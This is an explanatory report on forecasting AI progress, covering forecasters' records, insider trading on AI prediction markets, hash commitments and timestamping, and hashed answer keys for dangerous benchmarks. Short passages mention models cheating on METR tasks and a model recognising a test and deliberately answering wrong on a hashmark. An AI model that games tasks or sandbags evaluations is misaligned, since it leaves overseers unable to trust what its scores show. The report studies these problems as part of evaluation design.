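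Panel members have also forecast when AI would overtake them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives 2028 as the superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill. By July 2026, FRI thought AI had probably drawn level with superforecasters, a view it set out in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The 2028 forecast could still be right, since it was about when AI would beat superforecasters rather than match them.

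Other tests suggest that human and AI forecasters are closely matched. An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. But in a different Metaculus tournament that summer, ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The margin was too small to be statistically significant.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panelists which of several scenarios would best match reality, but incorrectly reported their answers as the chances of each scenario happening. A scenario can be the closest match without being a good one. After a reader objected in the comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI promised to correct the report.

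### Forecasts by individuals

In February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, one independent forecaster published predictions about the model, which he later scored. He estimated GPT-4's compute, used scaling laws to turn this into a loss, and used older models to turn the loss into an MMLU score. He predicted 79.4 percent, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. His prediction was closer than the previous record of 75.2 percent, which a forecast of no change would have given. He called his error of about 8 percent fairly accurate. Critics replied that he had predicted about 50 percent more mistakes than the model made, because he expected it to get 20.6 percent of the questions wrong and it got 13.6 percent wrong.

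His compute estimate was about a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure. OpenAI knew the real figure when it made its own forecast, but an outsider had to guess it.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI 2025 survey and now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on January 14. Her median forecast for the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be less than about 40 hours. In March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) on Planned Obsolescence. In it, she expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

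Cotra corrected her 24-hour forecast before it had failed, since 12 hours is only half of that. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks. METR's estimates can also depend heavily on how it counts cheating, so the original forecast might turn out too high under one way of counting and far too low under another.

She also scored ten forecasts without numbers, five months early, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She first judged this clearly wrong, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

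### Whether the errors run in one direction

Since 2021, these forecasters have underestimated language models more often than they have overestimated them. The largest errors, on MATH in 2022 and at the Mathematical Olympiad, were underestimates. SWE-bench in 2025 was one exception, and earlier evidence from Metaculus tends to show overestimates.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes an analysis of 64 AI questions that had resolved by July 2021. That analysis found weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. Another analysis, from March 2023, found that Metaculus was less accurate on some AI questions than on its questions as a whole. *Takeaways* itself covers 69 resolved questions and mostly evaluates the crowd's forecast when each question closed, which is when accurate forecasts are easiest to make.

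There appears to be no comparable public analysis of the AI capability questions that Metaculus resolved in 2026. Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments that year compared people with bots on many subjects. The examples in *FutureEval Spring Results* are how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public.

Forecasters who reacted to the record by raising every estimate would have made some of their forecasts worse. In the AI 2025 survey, Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen did worst relative to other entrants on RE-Bench, because they expected too much progress. Entrants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected them later, so a general belief in fast AI progress doesn't seem to help people predict next year's scores.

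The misses have more to do with forecasters' lack of information. A company that is training a model knows how much compute it is using, can test snapshots and has some idea of when it will release the model. Outsiders usually learn these things from the announcement, if at all, and a single announcement can raise the best score by more than a year of ordinary progress would. Google's researchers must have known Minerva's MATH score before it settled Steinhardt's question, and OpenAI's staff must have known o3's FrontierMath score before the AI 2025 entrants did.

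Forecasters sometimes learn a model's results before the public does. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and FRI's 2022 tournament knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months early and decided not to answer the MMLU questions. When he mentioned this in a comment on Steinhardt's second review, another reader replied that he should have used what he knew, because it would have made the forecast more accurate.

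## Prediction markets and inside information

On a prediction market, people bet on future events by trading contracts with each other. Someone who already knows when a model will come out, or how well it did on a test, can make far more money there than in a forecasting tournament. Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the main platforms, offer contracts on AI models.

### Reading a price as a probability

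A typical contract pays $1 if a company releases a certain model by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. If one trader pays 60 cents for "Yes", another pays 40 cents for "No", and whoever is right collects the dollar. Someone who thinks the release is 70 percent likely values a Yes contract at 70 cents, so they would buy it at 60. People who think the release is less than 60 percent likely buy No instead. The price moves until the money on the two sides balances, so traders read a price of 60 cents as a 60 percent chance.

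This reading is approximate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the contract has six months to run, the platform charges 2 cents per contract, and a savings account would earn 2 percent over that period.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 60.0 cents | 40.0 cents |
| Fee | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Interest lost while the money is locked up | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Total cost | 63.2 | 42.8 |

Buying Yes makes sense only for someone who thinks the release is more than 63.2 percent likely. Buying No makes sense only for someone who thinks it is less than 57.2 percent likely. Anyone in between has no reason to trade, so a price of 60 cents is compatible with a range of about six points. For a price p, a fee f and lost interest r on each dollar, the limits are

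buy Yes above p(1 + r) + f

buy No below p(1 + r) − r − f

and the gap between them is always 2f + r.

Locking up traders' money until a market resolves distorts very low and very high prices most. If a release within a year is impossible but Yes still costs 3 cents, a trader could correct the price by buying No for 97 cents and collecting $1 a year later, a return of about 3.1 percent. But if a savings account pays 4 percent, traders have little reason to make this trade. A platform can reduce this problem by paying interest on open positions.

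Thin trading adds to the uncertainty. When few people are trading, the lowest asking price for a Yes contract may be 65 cents while the highest bid is 55. If sellers are offering 200 contracts at 65 cents and 300 at 70, someone can buy them all for $340 and raise the last traded price to 70 cents, although nothing about the model has changed.

### What the contracts on AI models ask

Release contracts often come in a series with different deadlines. If "by March 31" costs 20 cents and "by June 30" costs 60 cents, traders are giving a 40 percent chance to a release between those dates. Polymarket's contracts on GPT-5 counted an open beta as a release, but not private access.

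Polymarket and Kalshi have also offered contracts on which company or model would lead Chatbot Arena, the website that ranks models by users' votes, on a given date. Each contender has its own Yes price, and the prices often add up to more than a dollar. If the prices for four companies are 55, 30, 15 and 5 cents, the total is 105 cents, so the favourite's implied chance is nearer 52 percent than 55. Chatbot Arena has published scores both with and without an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, so the contract must specify which score counts.

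The price in a leaderboard prediction market is a forecast of how users will vote. It gives only indirect evidence about whether a model can find software flaws or do research, and none about how often it will deceive its users. Markets therefore cover only a small part of what developers and evaluators could usefully predict.

### Dismissals, charges and suspicious wallets

WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for insider trading on prediction markets. In an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information on markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades.

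WIRED also reported an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspicious. The bets were on OpenAI events, including the launches of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. In the hours before the browser launch, 13 new wallets staked more than $309,000, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). Another new wallet won over $16,000 by betting in November 2023 that Sam Altman would return as chief executive, then became inactive.

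These patterns are suspicious, but they don't prove that anyone at OpenAI was trading. One person can own 13 wallets, and outsiders sometimes guess a launch from public hints. A search for new wallets that won a lot of money will also turn up some lucky ones, so it would help to know how many new wallets made large bets on OpenAI and lost.

In the most detailed case, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering in May 2026. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he drew on a confidential internal tool to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. It was the first such case against an employee of a public company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading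 Charge* (2026).

He allegedly bet on Google's list of the year's most popular searches. Fortune (2026) reports that he first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most searched-for person, then switched to the singer D4vd when the internal data changed. According to Coin Insider, Google put him on leave and said that using confidential information to bet is a serious violation of its policy.

Neither company's case is known to involve a model's test results. But an engineer or outside evaluator with early benchmark scores could do what prosecutors say Spagnuolo did with search data.

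### What the law and the platforms forbid

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, treats prediction market contracts as swaps, a type of derivative. Under Rule 180.1, the CFTC's main anti-fraud provision, trading on secret information is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained the information by deception or used it in breach of a duty to its source, according to The Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026).

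An OpenAI employee who bets on a confidential launch date breaches a duty to OpenAI. An evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement probably breaches a duty too. A stranger who bets after spotting a new model's name in an app's public code does not. The rule may even let a developer bet on its own launch if it misleads no one, because the secret belongs to the developer.

Kalshi's stricter rules bar anyone who has important non-public information about an event, or is in a position to get it, from trading on that event. They also bar anyone who can influence the outcome. An engineer who could look up the launch date is excluded even if they never do, so Kalshi doesn't have to prove what the engineer read. Fortune reports that Kalshi suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and fined the editor $20,000 after the editor bet about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's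 videos.

Polymarket said it cooperated with investigators in the Google case and was committed to "accurate, fair, and transparent markets", according to Arise TV. Its trades are public, but traders use pseudonymous wallets, so an employer that sees a suspicious bet may not be able to tell who made it.

OpenAI's policy prohibits employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, and the company says this includes prediction markets. An employer can enforce a rule like that whether or not the trade was a crime.

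The courts have not settled how far the federal law reaches. In September 2026, Spagnuolo asked a judge to dismiss the charges. According to TecnoAndroid's *Polymarket, la difesa dell’ingegnere Google*, his lawyers don't deny that he used internal data, but argue that his contracts were ordinary bets, not swaps, and that US law does not cover trades by a foreigner living in Zurich.

In another case, a federal court in New York refused to dismiss the charges on October 26, 2026, despite a similar argument. Prosecutors accuse Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier, of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket from classified knowledge of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The court ruled that the commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information, but left open whether the contracts were swaps, which depends on facts to be presented at trial (The Legal 500's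 *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026)).

Several states say the platforms are running illegal gambling businesses, while the CFTC says the contracts are swaps, which it has authority to regulate. If the courts reject the CFTC's view, the effects could extend beyond these two defendants, because the agency could lose both its claim to regulate the platforms and its insider-trading rule for them.

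The CFTC is still writing rules for these markets. In June 2026 it proposed a way to judge whether a contract is in the public interest (PYMNTS's *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What’s Allowed on Prediction Markets* (2026)). Another proposal, on December 3, deals mainly with misleading marketing and protecting customers' money, and the public has 60 days to comment (The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026)). The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has warned firms against insider trading, but he also said the agency often catches political figures only after they have tried to trade (Asianet Newsable's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Talks About Catching Political Figures*).

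### Whether insiders should be allowed to trade

Some people would let insiders trade because their bets move prices towards the truth. Kalshi and Polymarket have courted people with inside information, arguing that it adds "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. That seems to conflict with Kalshi's rules. The argument has some force for AI, because developers know things about unreleased models that the public would like to know, and an employee who risks money on a claim has a reason to get it right. If there were a contract on whether OpenAI would declare its next model a critical hacking risk, a sudden jump in the price could be an early warning.

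The market price would be a poor warning, though. Readers couldn't tell a leak from one rich trader's hunch, and the price would not explain what the model had done. Insiders also make the most money while everyone else is still wrong, so they have a reason to trade slowly and avoid moving the price. Fortune reports that Spagnuolo allegedly bet on D4vd even when Polymarket showed his chance as near zero. If the allegation is true, the price would have badly misinformed anyone relying on it even though an insider was already trading. An employee worried about a model could tell a regulator much more through a confidential disclosure.

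Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a dealer who buys and sells contracts thinks a release is 50 percent likely. Of every 100 traders, 10 know the answer and 90 buy or sell at random. If the release is coming, the dealer will meet 55 buyers and 45 sellers on average, and if it isn't, 45 buyers and 55 sellers. A purchase therefore raises the dealer's estimate to 55 percent, and a sale lowers it to 45. To avoid losing money, the dealer has to charge 55 cents for a Yes contract and pay only 45. If 30 of the 100 are insiders, the prices become 65 and 35.

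Each trade carries more information when insiders take part, as defenders of insider trading would expect. But an outsider with a slightly better forecast than the market can no longer profit from it, and may stop trading. That is a serious drawback if the aim is to record how well outsiders understand AI.

Insiders can make prices more accurate, which can also mislead anyone who uses the record to judge forecasting skill. If employees who have seen the launch schedule push the price from 30 to 95 cents the night before the launch, the market will look accurate in any test that uses the final price. Scoring the price from a month earlier would help, but some employees may already have known the date.

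Companies would probably also respond to leaks by telling fewer people. Outside evaluators have only recently gained close access to unreleased models, and a few profitable bets by their staff could give developers a good reason to take it away.

Prediction markets provide a more reliable public record if they bar insiders from trading. A ban keeps the best-informed people out of the market, but they can still register forecasts without betting on them. No platform will catch every insider, so market prices may still reflect inside information.

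### Betting on an outcome one controls

Traders who can influence an event may be tempted to change it. George Santos, a former congressman, traded Kalshi contracts on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. The CFTC found that he had made misleading public statements to affect the price. He agreed to give up about $17,570 in profits and pay a $17,500 penalty.

Insider trading on AI releases could do much more harm than misleading a market, because it could give employees a financial stake in safety decisions. An engineer might pay $20,000 for 50,000 contracts that will be worth $50,000 if a model is released by June 30 and nothing otherwise. If a safety test found a problem in the last week of June, the engineer would lose the $50,000 payout if the release were delayed past the deadline. A colleague who had bet against a release by June 30 would have a financial reason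 to invent a problem.

People outside the company can also influence leaderboards, because anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, but a trader who recognises a model's style could vote for it repeatedly.

An evaluator's published result could also determine how a prediction market contract pays out. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If METR's staff could bet on that number, they could profit from their choice of counting rule, and even an honest choice would look suspect. Evaluators can avoid this by forbidding staff to bet on any model they test and by fixing the counting rule before testing begins.

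## Sealing and timestamping a prediction

Someone who can't yet publish a forecast can still prove later that they made it. They publish a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and keep the text secret until the result is out.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The only known practical way to recover the text from a hash is to guess texts and hash each one.

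A forecaster can commit to a text in six steps:

1. Write the forecast.
2. Add a nonce, which is a long random string.
3. Hash the nonce and the text together.
4. Publish the hash and keep the nonce and text secret.
5. When the result is out, publish the nonce and text.
6. Let anyone recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

The published value, or commitment, is

c = SHA-256(nonce | text),

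where | means that one string follows the other.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties a commitment needs. It is hiding if the published value reveals nothing about the text, which prevents people from using the value to read the forecast early. It is binding if nobody, including the forecaster, can feasibly find a second text that fits the same value, so readers can be confident that the forecast wasn't changed after the value was published.

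Scientists once used anagrams to seal their claims. A LessWrong discussion, *Is there a convenient way to make "sealed" predictions?*, gives the example of Galileo, who announced a discovery about Saturn as a jumble of letters and unscrambled it later. Johannes Kepler rearranged the same letters into a message about two moons of Mars. Anagrams are a poor form of commitment because the same letters can fit more than one claim.

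A weak hash function has the same fault. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger published a hash of what they called their correct prediction in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*. They used MD5, an older hash function, and had prepared twelve documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. A PlayStation 3 took less than two days to compute each of the eleven matches they needed. If they hadn't explained the trick on the same page, they could have revealed the Obama document a year later and thrown away the others. Nobody has publicly shown two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a forecaster should use SHA-256 or something at least as strong.

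### Why the forecast needs a nonce

A benchmark score from 0 to 100, given to one decimal place, has only 1,001 possible values. If a forecaster hashes "63.5" and publishes the hash, anyone can hash all 1,001 values in well under a second and see which one matches.

Writing a longer forecast doesn't help much if readers can guess the wording. Suppose a forecaster always uses the same template and fills in a best guess, a lower limit and an upper limit. There are about 168 million ways to choose those three numbers in order. A computer that tries three million combinations a second can try them all in under a minute.

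A nonce makes it impractical to uncover a forecast by guessing, because an attacker has to guess the nonce as well. A random 16-byte nonce has 2^128 possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take around 10^19 years. The nonce has to come from a proper random generator, because a birthday or a favourite phrase is easy to guess. The forecaster also has to keep it safe, since nobody can open the commitment without it.

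### A sealed forecast in full

The forecaster has to settle every detail before sealing the text, because an edited version, even one that only clears up an ambiguity, won't match the hash. An invented example shows what a complete text might contain.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | Maria Keller, independent forecaster |
| Model | The first model that Company X sells to the public as "Model 5" |
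| Evaluation | Coding Test Z, version 2, all 500 problems |
| Harness | Company X's own, with one attempt per problem and no web access |
| Forecast | 60.0 percent, with an 80 percent interval from 52.0 to 69.0 |
| Baseline | 51.4 percent, the score of Model 4 |
| Results already seen | None for Model 5 |
| Source of the outcome | The first system card for Model 5; void if it gives no such score |
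| Scoring rule | Distance from the result in points, compared with the baseline's distance |
| Number of forecasts | One; the author has sealed no others about Model 5 |
| Opening | Within seven days of the system card, or on June 30, 2027, if that is earlier |
| Nonce | 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f |

Keller saves this as a plain text file, hashes the file and publishes the 64-character hash with her name. Suppose Model 5 later scores 57.2 percent. Keller then publishes the file, and a reader runs a standard command to check that its hash matches the one she published earlier. The reader can also score her forecast, which was off by 2.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the baseline.

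She has to keep the exact file and can't correct mistakes in it, because even an extra space or a different kind of line break would change the hash. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into software, reproduces its sealed plan with three statements that are no longer true, including one that the document contains no results. The study leaves the sealed file unchanged and explains these statements in a separate note, which is the right way to handle an error in a sealed text.

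### Proving the date

A hash doesn't show when it was made, so the forecaster needs some other way to show when they published it. Many researchers rely on their own records. For *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper on a model that writes database queries, the researchers hashed their plans in a private repository. Its timestamps place one plan seven minutes before its first result and another at the same moment as its result. The researchers disclose this and promise to use an external registry in future. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) also acknowledges that only a private repository records when its plan was frozen. Researchers can set the clocks on their own computers, so a reader who doesn't already trust them can't rely on these timestamps.

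The forecaster can instead publish the hash somewhere other people control, such as a newspaper or a public website. Readers then have to trust the publisher's date. A newspaper is hard to backdate because thousands of people hold copies. A website's owner can change a page and its date, so a post is better evidence if an independent archive has also saved it.

A timestamping authority offers a more formal service. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the standard, known as RFC 3161. The forecaster sends the authority a hash. The authority adds the time, signs both with a secret key and returns the signed token. It never sees the forecast, and the token doesn't name the requester. The time includes seconds, which would have helped settle whether OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before release.

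Readers have to trust the authority to keep an accurate clock and guard its key. Anyone who steals the key can issue tokens with any date, and readers then can't trust even genuine tokens without further evidence. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities, so that a forger would need both keys. Keys also weaken over time, so a forecaster with a long-range prediction should have the token timestamped again before its key becomes too weak.

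OpenTimestamps is a free service that uses the Bitcoin blockchain, so it doesn't rely on an authority. The blockchain is a public record of payments, and a worldwide network of computers adds a new block to it roughly every ten minutes. Rewriting an old block would require redoing the enormous amount of computation behind that block and every later one.

Putting every forecast into its own Bitcoin payment would be expensive, so OpenTimestamps combines many hashes in a Merkle tree. Take four files with hashes a, b, c and d:

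ab = SHA-256(a | b)

cd = SHA-256(c | d)

root = SHA-256(ab | cd)

Only the root goes into the blockchain. To prove that the third file was in the tree, its owner shows the file and the hashes d and ab. A reader hashes the file to get c, combines it with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and checks the result against the root. Doubling the number of files adds one hash to each proof. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that the service's creator used this method on 750 million files from the Internet Archive. A single tree of that size would need about 30 hashes per proof.

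The servers that build the trees can't forge a date, because readers check the proof against Bitcoin. But a server can go offline before the forecaster has downloaded the complete proof, so it helps to download it once Bitcoin has confirmed it, usually within a few hours. Peter Todd, who created the service, estimates that a block's time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day.

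That is good enough for a forecast made months ahead, but not for one made on the morning of a launch. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), the researchers anchored the plan for each step of their study in Bitcoin. For three of the steps, the block containing the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only the researchers' own logs show that the plan came first. They could have avoided this by waiting for the block before starting each step.

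An append-only log also uses a Merkle tree. Its operator adds each new hash to the end and regularly publishes a signed root. Anyone can use two roots and a short proof to check that the later tree contains everything in the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. The operator can still delay an entry, give it a false date when adding it, or show different trees to different people. Outsiders can detect conflicting trees by comparing the roots they received, and they can limit backdating by having each root timestamped elsewhere.

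| Method | Precision of the date | Whom readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's own repository | None that outsiders can check | The predictor |
| A newspaper or public website | A day or better | The publisher, unless others kept copies |
| RFC 3161 | Seconds | The authority, for its clock and its key |
| OpenTimestamps | A few hours | The Bitcoin network as a whole |
| Append-only log | Depends on the log | The operator, unless outsiders compare and stamp the roots |

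The study of written theories used both an RFC 3161 token and OpenTimestamps. This costs little and protects against a failure of either.

### Opening a forecast without its author's help

With an ordinary commitment, a forecaster who turns out to be wrong can refuse to reveal the text or claim to have lost it. Timed-release encryption locks the text until a set time, after which anyone can read it without the forecaster's help.

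An early approach was to lock a message behind a calculation that would take years. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years to solve. Two separate efforts solved it in 2019, one of them in two months on special hardware. This approach doesn't suit a forecaster who needs a text to open in a particular week, because the opening date depends on a guess about future computers.

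*tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, uses a group of organisations instead. The group, called the League of Entropy, operates a public service called drand, which ran on 23 computers at companies, universities and foundations when the paper was written. Each computer holds only a share of a secret key. At regular intervals, enough of them combine their shares to sign the number of the current round, and they publish the signature. With the right kind of encryption, someone can lock a text using the number of a future round, and the signature on that number will unlock it.

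The forecaster therefore picks the round that matches the opening date, encrypts the forecast and publishes the encrypted file. If rounds come every three seconds, a forecast that should open in 90 days needs the round

90 × 86,400 / 3 = 2,592,000

places ahead of the current one. When the signature for that round appears, anyone can read the forecast. The League doesn't know that the forecast exists, and the forecaster can't stop it from opening. drand (2023) announced in March 2023 that its main network supported this.

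Readers and forecasters have to trust that not enough of the computers will collude to open texts early, and that enough will still be running on the day the texts are due to open. Someone also has to keep a copy of the encrypted file. A company might reasonably worry about this arrangement, because it could never withdraw a forecast that turned out to contain a trade secret.

A fixed opening date also causes problems when a model comes out late. If a model slips from May to September, a forecast locked until June will open before the tests are finished and might influence the testers. The forecaster can set the automatic opening for a much later date, publish an ordinary commitment to the same text, and reveal the text manually when the result appears. The automatic opening is then needed only if the forecaster fails to reveal the text.

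### Opening only the winners

A valid seal proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not what the author knew at the time. Keller states in her text that she had seen no results for Model 5, which cryptography can't verify.

A seal also does not show whether the author sealed other texts. Todd gives the example of someone who wants to prove what a colleague said in an online chat last year. A timestamp on the chat log is weaker evidence than it seems, because the person could have stamped two conflicting logs at the time and presented the more useful one later.

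Forecasters can do this on a larger scale. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. Someone who seals all of them, which is free with OpenTimestamps, is certain to have one that is entirely right. After the results are out, they can open that one and never mention the other 1,023.

An expert who gets each yes-or-no question right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, has about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of getting ten out of ten. Someone tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance. If each seals one set of answers, the expert is about 357 times as likely to have a perfect one. If each seals all 1,024 possible sets, both are certain to have a perfect one, so revealing it is no evidence of skill.

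Numerical forecasts are even easier to fake. A forecaster who seals one prediction for every whole number from 0 to 100 will always have one within half a point of the score.

One remedy is to declare the number of predictions in advance. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, does this for a tool designed to spot medical topics before they become popular. Each list has exactly 20 places, because a list that could keep growing would eventually include a success. Gracia has declared six sealed bets, which he will judge in 2029 and 2030, and has already published how he will interpret a failure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) also lists its frozen plans together, including one with a null result, one whose hypothesis failed and one that the researchers never ran.

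The forecaster can also publish a single commitment to the whole set. A Merkle tree works well for this, as long as each prediction has its own nonce. Without nonces, opening one prediction could expose its neighbour, because the proof includes the neighbour's hash. For his latest two bets, Gracia commits to every line with a separate 16-byte random string, so he can reveal one line without revealing the rest. The forecaster should publish the number of predictions along with the root. Readers can check that number only when the forecaster opens the whole tree, so a rule should require the forecaster to open it once the results are in.

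A Merkle tree doesn't stop someone from making 1,024 trees. Gracia says he declares every list he withdrew before circulating it, but he doesn't publish the files that record the withdrawals, so readers have to take his word that the record is complete.

Compulsory opening works for predictions that everyone knows exist. A contest can give an unopened prediction the worst possible score, so forecasters have no reason to hide a wrong one. Timed release opens predictions automatically. A pseudonymous LessWrong user called George built a web app that combines several of these ideas. It displays the hash and a short public description, reveals the text on the chosen date and doesn't let users delete a claim. George can read the sealed claims in the database, so the app isn't suitable for a company's secrets. He considered timed-release encryption too immature to use, although drand already offered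 it.

Sealing and timestamping don't help if readers don't know whose predictions to count, so forecasters should publish all their commitments under their own names in one place, and readers should ignore any that appear elsewhere. Forecasters should also include their names in the sealed text. Otherwise a rival could copy Keller's hash on the day she publishes it, wait for her to reveal the text, and claim to have written it first. RFC 3161 tokens don't prevent this because they omit the requester's name.

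A group of friends can still cheat by dividing the possible answers among themselves. If 1,024 people each seal a different set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions under their own names, one of them will get every answer right and may sincerely believe they are skilled at prediction. The remedy is to judge everyone who entered, which requires a registry or another party to keep a full list of entrants.

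### Sealed predictions about AI so far

No sealed forecast of how an unreleased frontier model would perform appears to be public. OpenAI came closest with its forecasts for GPT-5.4, but it deposited them with a registry, and its paper doesn't mention a hash.

Researchers have sealed predictions about models that already exist. In the best-documented case, a study of how language models turn theories into software, the researchers sealed a 101,629-byte plan on August 4, 2026, before randomly assigning the experiment's conditions. At least one of their criteria for success failed, and they published the verdict "not supported" with the original file and instructions for checking it, so readers don't have to trust them about the date or wording. However, the prediction was about the outcome of their own experiment, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone can foresee what a new model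 will do.

Other seals are weaker. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) stores each test plan with its hash, and software checks that they match whenever someone changes the repository. This catches accidental edits, but whoever controls the repository could replace both the plan and the hash. *Articulation Upper Bounds* prints only the start of each hash, sometimes only eight characters. A computer trying three million variations of a text per second would typically need about 24 minutes to find one whose hash begins with the same eight characters. Nothing suggests the researchers did this, but printing all 64 characters would have ruled it out.

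Some claimed seals don't exist. Halflight's *Five Predictions, Hashed and Sealed* (2026), a web page of predictions about AI and consciousness, describes each prediction as hashed and timestamped in the Bitcoin blockchain. In place of the five hashes, however, the page has a placeholder stating that they are still to be computed.

Developers don't seal forecasts of their next models, perhaps because they see little benefit. Nobody currently expects them to make these forecasts, and a developer that seals one and gets it wrong has to publish an embarrassing miss or explain its silence. Confidentiality can't be the full explanation, since a commitment with a good nonce reveals nothing about the forecast.

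### Hashing the answers to a dangerous test

Evaluators sometimes need to hide the answers to a test rather than a forecast. A public benchmark on biological weapons, complete with an answer key, would be a handy guide for terrorists. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes publishing the questions with hashed answers:

1. Experts write questions, hash their answers and send both to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the answers.
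3. The experts answer the questions they can, and hash these answers too.
4. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree, then publishes the rest.

A developer can now give the questions to its model, hash the model's answers and count the matches. Neither the developer nor the auditor needs to see the answer key. The method works only for questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a correct answer spelled differently would produce a different hash.

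A hashmark can't use a secret nonce, because the developer must be able to repeat the calculation. Bricman adds the question to the answer before hashing. This prevents an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashes on every question, but not from guessing the answer to a particular question.

Bricman suggests slowing down guessing with a hash function that takes about a minute to compute on one processor core. At that speed, an attacker needs at most two minutes for a yes-or-no question and less than 17 hours for a score with 1,001 possible values. A list of 100,000 chemical names would take about 69 days on one core but less than 17 hours on 100 cores, so the answers have to be obscure as well as exact.

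Language models make guessing easier. A model that rarely gives the right answer first may still include it among its 100 most likely answers, and an attacker can check all 100 in under two hours. Bricman replies that such a model already had some of the dangerous knowledge. That is partly true, but the attacker learns from the hashmark which of the 100 candidates is right. The problem will get worse as models improve, because their lists of likely answers will get shorter.

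Hashmarks also depend on the honesty of whoever runs the test. A developer can report a low score when the true score was high, and a model that recognises the test could deliberately give wrong answers.

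## Who can hold a confidential forecast

The best forecast of an unreleased model will usually come from people who know how much compute the developer used, what the training data contained and how the early snapshots scored. Developers keep this information secret. They can prove the date of a forecast by publishing its hash, but a person or organisation, called the holder, still has to keep the full text, check that it is definite enough to score, and reveal it once the result is out. The choice of holder affects how many people learn the developer's secrets and whether anyone hears about a forecast that failed.

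### What a forecaster needs to know

*Declare and Justify* lists what evaluators would have to track to forecast a future model's capabilities: total training compute, architecture changes, data quality, the training setup and other algorithmic improvements. Forecasts of release dates and behaviour need other facts, and leaking any of this information could do some harm.

| Fact | What it helps to forecast | Possible harm from disclosure |
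|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loss and, less reliably, benchmark scores | Competitors learn the size and rough cost of the run |
| Architecture, data and training methods | How far the model will depart from the trend in compute | Competitors copy the methods |
| Scores of early snapshots | The finished model's scores | Thieves learn which model is worth stealing |
| Planned release date | Which company will lead on a given day | Competitors time their launches to match, and traders bet on it |
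| Safeguards and product settings | Rates of refusal and misbehaviour | Attackers plan ways round the safeguards |
| Users' conversations | Rates of misbehaviour in real use | Users lose their privacy |

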